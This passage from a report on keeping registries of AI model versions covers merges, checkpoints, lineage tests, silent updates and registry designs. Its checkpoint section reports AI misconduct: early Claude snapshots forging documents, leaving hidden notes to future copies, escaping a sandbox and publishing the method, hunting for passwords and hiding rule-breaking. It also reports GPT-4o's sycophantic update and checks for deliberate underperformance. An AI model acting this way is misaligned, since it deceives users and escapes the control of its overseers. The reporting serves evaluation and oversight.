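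A merge recipe is no longer enough to identify a model once training resumes. When human judges compared Command A with GPT-4o on coding tasks, they preferred Command A 30 per cent of the time when it had only been merged, and 46.8 per cent after further training, called polishing. Tests of the merged model would have been a poor guide to the polished one, so the two need separate records.

### Whether a merge stays safe

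Safety behaviour is less certain than ability to survive merging. Hammoud and colleagues warned in 2024 that popular merging methods pass on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise. One badly aligned parent can therefore make the merged model unsafe even if the other parents passed their safety tests.

Merging can also make a model less safe even when neither parent was badly trained. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models, in proportions from 10 to 90 per cent. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of avoiding toxic text fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen, so a developer that repeated only its capability tests would have missed the decline in safety.

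The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe. The first reason doesn't apply to a developer that keeps its base model private. The second is plausible when a model is merged with its own base, but less so when two fine-tunes with different weaknesses are merged.

The safety expert was one of six models merged to make Command A, and Cohere reports that polishing, which came after the last merge, had the largest effect on the model's ability to answer safely and helpfully. The safety expert's test results therefore couldn't replace tests of the finished model. It makes sense to run the same short set of tests on every merge a developer intends to use as on every fine-tune, and those tests should cover refusals as well as ability.

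### How licences define a derivative

Some model licences already cover models trained on the original model's outputs, as well as models built from its weights. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, apply to Google's open Gemma models except Gemma 4, which has its own licence. They define "Model Derivatives" as modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs "to cause that model to perform similarly". The last group expressly includes models trained on text that Gemma generated, but the text itself is not a derivative.

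This definition has no compute threshold. Unlike New York's original clause on distillation, it doesn't require the student to be smaller than its teacher. A merge that contains Gemma's weights would almost certainly also count. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* apply the same definition to a set of medical models.

Under Gemma's licence, whether a student model counts as a derivative depends partly on why it was trained. A company that trains a student to imitate Gemma has made a derivative, but one that trains a student on Gemma-generated number lists for an unrelated task may not have, even if the student picks up one of Gemma's traits. A registry designed only to comply with the licence could therefore leave out links between models that a safety team needs.

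Other terms forbid distillation instead of classifying the result. The terms Databricks publishes for Google's hosted models bar customers from using the outputs to develop a similar or competing product. A developer that complies has no such distilled model to register, but it still needs to know where its training data came from to show that it complied.

Under the Gemma terms, a company that distributes a derivative must pass on Google's use restrictions, and offering the model as an online service counts as distribution. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the company must delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. To do that, it would have to find every student model it had trained to imitate Gemma, including those with none of Gemma's weights.

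## Evidence on intermediate checkpoints

People choose to make each fine-tune, distilled student and merge, but training software saves checkpoints automatically, and a single run can produce thousands. Most are useful only if the run crashes. A checkpoint needs its own registry entry mainly if it marks the end of a training stage or if people have tested it, deployed it or used it to make another model.

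### How many checkpoints a run produces

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. If a developer saves it every hour for 90 days, the 2,160 copies take up 4.3 petabytes. The optimiser state needed to resume training adds much more. In a common setup, the software also stores a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running statistics. Each save then takes 14 terabytes, and the full set takes about 30 petabytes.

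A developer can delete most intermediate checkpoints once the training run has safely moved past them. Developers who publish their checkpoints do so at very different intervals. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 has a public checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, or roughly 1,400 over 6 trillion tokens. Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, has one about every 210 billion tokens, or about 70 in total.

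Even researchers who study the training process test only a small sample of checkpoints. The same paper used 17 of the OLMo 3 checkpoints and took more of them from early in training, where faster change was expected. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) sampled early training even more heavily in Pythia, a family of small models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Of the 27 Pythia checkpoints it used, 11 came from the first 512 of 143,000 training steps. Those 11 are of little use to a safety team because a model that early in training can barely write a sentence.

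### How abilities grow during training

Pythia let outsiders follow a model's abilities through training, but its models are too weak for many current tests. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on a task that involves using labels given in the prompt, and all six performed at chance.

OLMo 2 did better, and its skills appeared in a fixed order. The 1-billion-parameter model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. The ability to give no label when none was repeated came later. The model still gave a label on 60 per cent of such prompts after 315 billion tokens, and on 13 per cent after 839 billion. The hardest skill, finding the right label by its class, never appeared in this model. The 7-billion-parameter version had it by 630 billion tokens and was no better at it after 3.9 trillion.

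The second skill could have developed gradually over the 524 billion tokens of training between the two checkpoints, although it seems to appear suddenly. At OLMo 3's publishing interval, about 125 checkpoints would fit in that gap.

Other abilities clearly grow more smoothly within a stage. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 models write step-by-step instructions for practical tasks:

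| Point in training | Score, 1 billion parameters | Score, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 4.74 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 7.10 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 7.66 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 8.84 |
| End of pre-training | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 |

Within pre-training, the scores of earlier checkpoints predict those of later ones fairly well. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the way through pre-training, the larger model gained about 0.87 points each time its training doubled. Continuing that trend gives 9.1 at the end of pre-training, not far below the actual 10.43. But the trend gave no reason to expect a score of 22.29 after mid-training, a shorter stage that continues base training on selected data. Post-training then raised the larger model's score by 5 points and slightly lowered the smaller one's.

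There is a good case for giving the last checkpoint of each training stage its own entry, but a weak one for treating the checkpoints 40 and 80 per cent of the way through a stage as different models. The exception is when a skill appears in the middle of a stage. A developer worried about a particular skill can test a few widely spaced checkpoints and, if two neighbours differ sharply, test some of those in between, provided it has kept them.

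### Why a mid-run test can understate ability

At the end of pre-training, the larger OLMo 2 model's score was less than 40% of its final score. A developer that tested this checkpoint as it stood would have greatly underestimated the finished model.

One is the learning rate. During most of pre-training, many developers keep it high, and the weights keep overshooting the best values. Near the end, the developer lowers the learning rate and the weights settle. The other reason is that a base model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so it may fail a test even if it has the knowledge to pass. (Mid-training also brought new data, so the OLMo 2 scores can't separate these effects.)

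A developer can estimate what a mid-run checkpoint could do by copying it, training the copy briefly with a falling learning rate, and testing the result. This takes compute and produces another set of weights to record. If the checkpoint has not been trained to follow instructions, the developer can also give the copy a short round of instruction training before testing it.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

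Averaging recent checkpoints gives most of the benefit of lowering the learning rate and takes much less compute. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance researchers averaged checkpoints from models they were training at a constant learning rate. Without further training, this raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 61.6.

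Some simple algebra explains why this works. Suppose a model starts with weights w, and training then makes four changes, u₁ to u₄, with a checkpoint after each. The first checkpoint contains only u₁, the second contains u₁ and u₂, and so on. The average of the four is:

w + u₁ + ¾u₂ + ½u₃ + ¼u₄

The later a change to the weights came in training, the less of it remains in an average of checkpoints, much as if the developer had steadily lowered the learning rate. The match is only approximate, because a lower learning rate would also have altered the later changes themselves. *WSM* (2025) extends this idea to convert various ways of lowering the learning rate into weighted averages of checkpoints.

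To test the comparison directly, the ByteDance researchers also took the 13-billion-parameter model after 1.4 trillion tokens of training and trained two copies for another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one at a falling rate. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints was clearly better than either copy at first, and later about as good as the falling-rate copy.

The best interval between averaged checkpoints was about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion for the 100-billion-parameter one. Early in training, averaging checkpoints that were too far apart made the model worse. The researchers settled on averaging ten checkpoints, so a developer using this method on the larger model has to keep checkpoints spanning about 700 billion tokens. The averaging formula matters less. A plain average had the lowest and most stable error in *Extra-Merge*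 (2026), and ByteDance found that giving later checkpoints more weight helped only early in training.

Averaging checkpoints also helps less once the learning rate has fallen. Nvidia used averaging to monitor the training described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) without separate runs with a falling learning rate. The averages mostly lost their advantage over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found only small possible gains at that stage, and its developers did not replace their chosen checkpoint with an average by default.

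Nvidia still chose an average, covering 500 billion tokens, as its final base model. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base models of OLMo 2 are also averages, of several parallel mid-training runs. A released base model may therefore not match any checkpoint saved during training. In that case, its registry entry has to list its parents, as for any merge.

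If a mid-run checkpoint scores just below a dangerous level, the developer should also test an average of the run's checkpoints. The average may score several points higher, and a thief who copied ten checkpoints could make the same one.

### How early and final versions differ in developers' tests

System cards, the reports developers publish on tests of their models, sometimes include results for several late checkpoints, often called snapshots. An early example is OpenAI's card for o1, its reasoning model from December 2024. The card, as reposted in *Scope of testing*, lists a near-final checkpoint and the release version. OpenAI argued that its earlier test results still applied because the base model was unchanged and later post-training had made only incremental improvements, such as better instruction following. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that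 most of the card was not about the model customers received. OpenAI's argument is weak because even a small amount of post-training can change a model a lot.

OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its next reasoning model, o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). This is a better approach because testers can measure for themselves how the early and final versions differ.

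In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo's examples, which include forged legal documents and hidden notes to future copies of the model. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour. In a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, it attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, a problem Anthropic had not yet corrected.

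That explanation is plausible, but according to a comment quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic didn't engage Apollo again for the final tests, so the group that had reported the problem didn't check the fix.

The clearest comparison of early and later abilities comes from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had two checkpoints of the model attack simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of AISI's first results, reports that the earlier checkpoint completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one completed the same attack in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, which no model had solved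 before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With so few attempts, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three successes on one network about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

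Epoch AI distinguished two versions of Mythos Preview: an early checkpoint and the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received. Before that, some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was roughly right for the early checkpoint. Both versions had the same name, so readers could easily apply a result for one to the other.

Mythos Preview's behaviour changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a few dozen significant incidents during the model's internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords they were not supposed to have, and a few tried to hide rule-breaking.

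Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response. It found no clear case of a cover-up by the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Results from an early checkpoint can therefore understate the released model's capabilities and overstate its bad behavior. A developer that wants to reuse early results has to justify doing so separately for each kind of test.

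Anthropic usually repeats its tests on the final snapshot. Unless otherwise noted, the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from that snapshot. One exception to the usual practice is a comparison of Mythos Preview with competitors' models, which used an earlier version that Anthropic expected to be less robust than the final one. That version isn't identified precisely, so readers can't match it to the version used in any other test. Listing a checkpoint identifier beside each result would solve this.

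Old checkpoints can also help a developer evaluate the final model. If a model scores worse on a dangerous-capability test late in training, it may have lost the skill, or it may be underperforming deliberately. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes how Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in an earlier model. Another model graded 1,000 test transcripts from the final snapshot, two partly trained snapshots, and a version without safeguards. Staff also compared earlier and later checkpoints to find sharp falls in scores, and examined those cases. They found no explicit underperformance.

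### Approving an early checkpoint for internal use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's employees could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour check before the first usable version could run in internal coding tools. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of test at once, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to persuade the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

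The check found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, but it missed the most serious behaviour that employees later encountered. Some of this behaviour was too rare to find in a day. Anthropic estimates that early versions broke rules and tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The long working sessions in which problems occurred were also hard to simulate.

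Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models and to rehearse it on an even earlier snapshot. The check is still worth doing to catch obvious problems, but approval of one snapshot is weak evidence about the next, especially when the developer changes the training in between. Each snapshot that employees use for work should therefore have its own entry, listing the approval date and the tests that supported the approval.

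OpenAI introduced a similar rule for Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypts Astra checkpoints and limits access to them.

A checkpoint can cause harm before anyone approves it for work, because developers give it tools during reinforcement learning and testing. OpenAI therefore requires monitoring of all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it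 covers. This rule doesn't require a separate registry entry for each checkpoint, as long as the registry shows which run a checkpoint came from and how capable that model is.

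## What public repositories and deployed models show

Developers seldom reveal how many checkpoints and derivatives they keep, but outsiders can study commercial services and the models published on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Derivatives on Hugging Face multiply quickly, and often nobody records where they came from. In commercial services, a model can change substantially while its name stays the same.

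### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a parent model and its fine-tune. Their counts of longer chains imply that about 21 per cent of these fine-tunes started from another fine-tune, and about 6 per cent are at least three steps from the original model in their family tree. A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

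Most branches of a model's family tree end quickly. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. The European rule would probably count the whole tree as one model, unless an outside company had retrained one of the derivatives very heavily.

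*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counted 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face. People added 1.15 million of them in 2025, or about 3,100 a day. But models with two or more rounds of derivation account for only 7 per cent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

The field for a model's parent, the model it was derived from, is optional and nobody verifies it (*modelDNA*, 2026). *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of models named a parent, though some of the rest have none because their developers trained them from scratch. It also reports that over 60 per cent have no documentation at all, whereas Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the standard description page, for 67 per cent. The studies may have counted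 differently, since some cards contain only a few characters. A derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's.

Wrong parent declarations seem much rarer than missing ones. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their declared parents, and two didn't match. If the sample was representative, the true error rate could be between well under 1 per cent and about 7 per cent. A handful of other models resembled their declared parent but resembled a different model more.

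Horwitz and colleagues want to map the whole repository as a graph, with a point for each model and an arrow for each change to its weights. Their first version covers about 63,000 models. It can be used to estimate missing test results. Only 300 of 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B had a recorded score on a test of truthfulness, and the average score of a model's nearest relatives predicted its own score surprisingly well. This works for typical derivatives, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that a close relative can behave very differently.

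Lineage also matters for licences. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in about 15 per cent of them, usually with fewer restrictions on the child. Many derivatives of Gemma, for example, carry a permissive licence that omits the restrictions Google's terms require distributors to pass on.

This evidence is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer holds. Hugging Face contains what people chose to publish, including thousands of small fine-tunes by hobbyists and many image models. A developer's private storage has far more intermediate checkpoints, failed experiments and specialist models made to train other models. The public links also mostly record changes to weights, so they miss many student models trained on a teacher's outputs. A developer can avoid most of the gaps in its own records, because its training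 software can automatically record the file it loaded as the parent.

### A lineage test that uses the weights

If nobody recorded a model's parent, researchers can sometimes identify it later. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two sets of weights derive from the same random initialization.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose order doesn't matter. If someone swaps two units along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. But ordinary training leaves each unit in its place, so unit 500 in a fine-tune still resembles unit 500 in the original. In an unrelated model, unit 500 resembles it no more than any other unit does. The test uses this fact in four steps:

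1. Take the same layer from both models and list the weights that feed each hidden unit.
2. Compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
4. Calculate how likely that result would be for unrelated models, and combine the probabilities from all layers.

The measure in step 3 is Spearman's rank correlation:

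r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, each d is 0 and r is 1. If five units pair with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and r is 0.3, which could easily be luck. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units in each layer, and with that many, luck rarely produces a correlation much above 0.01.

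Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small probabilities of a chance result. Users can set the false-alarm rate by choosing how small that probability must be. The test also did not falsely match two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random initial weights.

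The relationship was still recognisable after heavy retraining. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 had. That exceeds Europe's one-third criterion, so a derivative can count as a new model in law and still have an easily recognisable origin.

Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats the test, because it destroys the order that the test looks for without changing any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a tougher version for models in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Both sets have to be shuffled together, or the model stops working. The tougher test pairs up the units twice, once for each set of weights, using the activity that set produces, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

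This version of the test can also compare models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. The test still worked when single layers were retrained from scratch. Its false-alarm rate isn't mathematically guaranteed, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with chance.

Neither version can detect distillation into a student with its own random starting weights, because Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent of its teacher. The tests also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling.

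### A lineage test that uses only answers

An outsider usually can't see a commercial model's weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the text a model returns. They assume that a derivative's output still matches its parent's unusually often.

The difficulty is in defining "unusually". Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than the separately trained original Llama did. Nikolić and colleagues don't set a fixed threshold for similarity. They compare the suspected parent with a group of control models that are known not to be the parent:

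1. Write random short prompts, avoiding those with an obvious next word.
2. Collect the next token from the model under test, each possible parent and each control.
3. Calculate how often the model under test agrees with each of the others.
4. Take the model with the highest agreement. If it is a possible parent, check that its lead over every other model is too large to be luck.

Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 40 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30 per cent. The standard error of the difference is:

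√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

The 10-point lead is almost five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. Each extra control adds another chance of a false result, so the method uses stricter limits when there are more controls.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face. In this table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent the test found.

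| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts finds more derivatives but also produces more false matches, because the test starts to detect small similarities between models that were trained similarly but aren't derivatives. A set of 500 prompts selected as the most informative worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

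The controls matter even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller, more varied group. If all the controls are general chatbots, a coding model will seem related to any other coding model. Heavy retraining can hide a real relationship, and so can a developer who deliberately alters the model's answers. None of the models tested had more than 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may differ for frontier models.

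### Whether these tests could check a registry

A developer has the weights of its own models, so it can use the more accurate test. This needn't take long, since the modelDNA tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, around 1 or 2 per cent of the file at 16 bits per weight. A developer could run a check like this on every entry to find models listed in the wrong family, such as a fine-tune of DeepSeek's V4-Flash recorded under V4-Pro.

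The test is much less useful within a family, because everything made from one pre-training run shares a starting point. A fine-tune would pass the test no matter which of the run's checkpoints the registry listed as its parent. Measuring the distance between weights, as Spanner does, can suggest a closer relative but doesn't prove which model came first.

The weight test would also miss what DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models learned from DeepSeek. Comparing models' behaviour might fill some of these gaps. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour and detected relationships that nobody had documented. But no comparison can reveal a model missing from the registry unless somebody finds its file.

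The acceptable error rate depends on the purpose. For modelDNA, which anyone can use on public models, the worst failure is to falsely accuse someone of copying. Nikolić and colleagues describe a company that discovers a fault in a base model and has to find every product built on it. In that case, missing a derivative is worse than a false match, because the derivative stays in use, while a false match leads only to an unnecessary check. At 85 per cent recall, a search for 1,000 derivatives would miss 150. These tests are therefore good for spot checks and for identifying stray files, but a poor substitute for recording the parent when the model is made.

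### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name in the year after its launch in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

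OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which appears to have weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

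Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" had meant the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. All of these were one model under the European rule, but they were different models for a safety team, because test results from one day could be wrong the next.

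### Serving faults with the same weights

A service can also get worse without any new training. In 2024 users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had declined since its release. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same unchanging file, and that he didn't see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The following year, Anthropic found three such places. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation:

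- A routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from three Claude models.
- A fault in the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

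Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and requires equivalent results from each, but the faults affected each kind differently, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the start of one bug to 5 August, a month before it was fixed, and denies that the company ever reduces quality on purpose.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made the tool clear it again on every later turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. On 16 April, Anthropic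 added a system-prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of testing had revealed no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes an AMD executive who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Two people could therefore use the same weights on the same day and get answers of different quality. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the tool's system prompt.

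### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Many customers use a model through a company other than its developer, and that company may serve something other than what it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tune, or a model from a different family. A registry might list the quantised copy as a version of the same model, so whether a customer who receives it has been cheated can depend on whether the seller counts it as a distinct model.

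*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and switches at services that resell access to models. The cause may be dishonesty, cost-cutting or a mistake. The paper's own test is to request random-looking text, because models have recognisable biases when generating it. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, and reports tests of 16 commercial services. Such fingerprints aren't proof, since a dishonest seller can train a weaker model to imitate them.

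Partial replacement is harder to detect. If a seller uses a substitute for 5 per cent of requests, the chance that 20 test requests all reach the real model is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest company can serve the right model with different settings from the tester's, and a simple comparison would wrongly flag this as substitution. The paper requires a test to flag each honest service no more than 10 per cent of the time. That is still often enough that a customer should repeat the test before complaining.

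### What a hash identifies

These cases show that the hash, or fingerprint, of a weight file is the right way for a registry to find duplicates and to check that a server has loaded the file a safety team approved. The hash is much less useful as a description of the model that users interact with.

| Change | Example | Does the hash of the weight file change? |
|---|---|---|
| New post-training | GPT-4o's April 2025 update | Yes |
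| System prompt | OpenAI's temporary fix; Claude Code's length limit | No |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Code in March 2026 | No |
| Conversation history sent to the model | Claude Code's lost reasoning | No |
| Serving software | The 2025 compiler fault | No |
| Precision, if the server rounds weights as it loads them | A cheaper way to run the same file | No |
| Order of the hidden units | The trick that defeats the simpler weight test | Yes, but the answers stay the same |

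A hash also doesn't measure the size of a change. Altering one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different hash, just as retraining the whole model does. A hash doesn't record lineage either, so the registry has to store each model's parents separately.

*Stemma* (2026), which describes another test for inferring a model's lineage from its outputs, distinguishes the underlying model from a model instance, which is that model plus the configuration through which people use it. A developer can record an instance by listing the weight file's hash, any adapters, the system prompt, the precision, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the versions of the serving software and hardware. Hashing that list gives the instance an identifier that changes whenever a listed item changes.

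Publishing these identifiers would let customers see when something changed, although they would have to trust the developer to report them correctly. Even an accurate list would not have revealed the 2025 compiler fault, because the recorded settings could all be right while the chips produced wrong answers. The developer has to keep testing the live service to catch that kind of fault.

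## How finely a registry should record: four designs on one example

A developer's registry could be anything from a two-line list of products to a record of every weight file that the training software saves. To compare four designs, suppose that a developer pre-trains a base model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP and saves 2,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, the last of which is the finished base model. It then makes:

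- **Alder**, a reinforcement-learning version of the base model, which takes another 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP and goes on sale to the public;
- a variant of Alder without refusals, which takes 10²¹ FLOP and helps the safety team find out what Alder could do at worst;
- **Alder Mini**, a smaller public model that learns from Alder's outputs, starting from random weights, in its own pre-training run of 3×10²⁵ FLOP;
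- a merge that averages Alder with the variant without refusals, which employees use as a coding assistant because it turns down fewer requests;
- 40 adapters for Alder, each of which takes 10²⁰ FLOP and serves one customer;
- a quantised copy of Alder, which answers some customers' requests when demand is high.

One of the adapters, trained on virology papers, makes Alder far more capable in that field, but nobody knows this until somebody tests it. The family has 2,045 weight files in all. (A real one would have more, because the later training runs save checkpoints too.)

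### The four designs

**One entry per released name.** The simplest registry lists the names that customers can request, here Alder and Alder Mini. Developers mostly organise their system cards by release. McKernon and colleagues propose that governments keep a similar registry and register models shortly before public release. Each family would have one full entry for its most capable version, and less capable versions would add only a name. Their precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts a single registration for medicines that differ only in dose but requires a separate one if the drug enters the body in a different way. They point out that the GPT-3 family grew from eight models at publication to at least fifty by 2024, too many for separate entries.

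A registry of names leaves out everything that stays inside the company. It also can't show when a name starts to refer to different weights, as "Alder" does whenever the quantised copy takes over. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores developers on what they disclose after release, therefore rejects a general family name as a version identifier if the developer could redirect it to another model.

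**One entry per pre-training run.** The European Commission counts a provider's models by pre-training run, and Google DeepMind's safety framework uses nearly the same definition. The Alder family again gets two entries, but they divide the family differently. The base model's entry also covers Alder, the variant without refusals, the merge, the adapters and the quantised copy.

**One design gives each item above a cutoff its own entry.** In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) suggested registering models above a size and capability threshold set slightly above GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues later gave example figures, under which a model would qualify with 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. It would also qualify with only 10²³ FLOP if its training data came mainly from a high-risk field such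 as biological weapons, or if it demonstrably made such work easier. Both proposals are for government-run registries, and neither sets out how a developer should keep its own.

A developer that used a compute cutoff internally would have to decide which compute to count. If it counted the total behind each file, as California's SB 53 does, a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce 1,378 entries: the last 1,334 checkpoints (spaced 1.5×10²³ FLOP apart), Alder, and the 43 files made from Alder by fine-tuning, merging or quantisation. Alder Mini would have no entry, even though it is a public product. If the developer counted only the compute added since the parent model, with a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would get three entries: the base model, Alder and Alder Mini.

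In **a full log with a short list**, software automatically records every weight file with its hash and parents, and the developer selects a short list of distinct models from that log. Research software already contains the main parts. When a training job finishes, *Gypscie* uses the job's number and logs to update its catalogue and look up where the model came from, without manual entry. *EvalRx* (2026) describes a system that repairs models in repeated rounds and keeps a graph of their versions, including rejected candidates. A repaired model becomes the next version only if it passes tests on cases not used to choose the repair, and people must approve any deployment.

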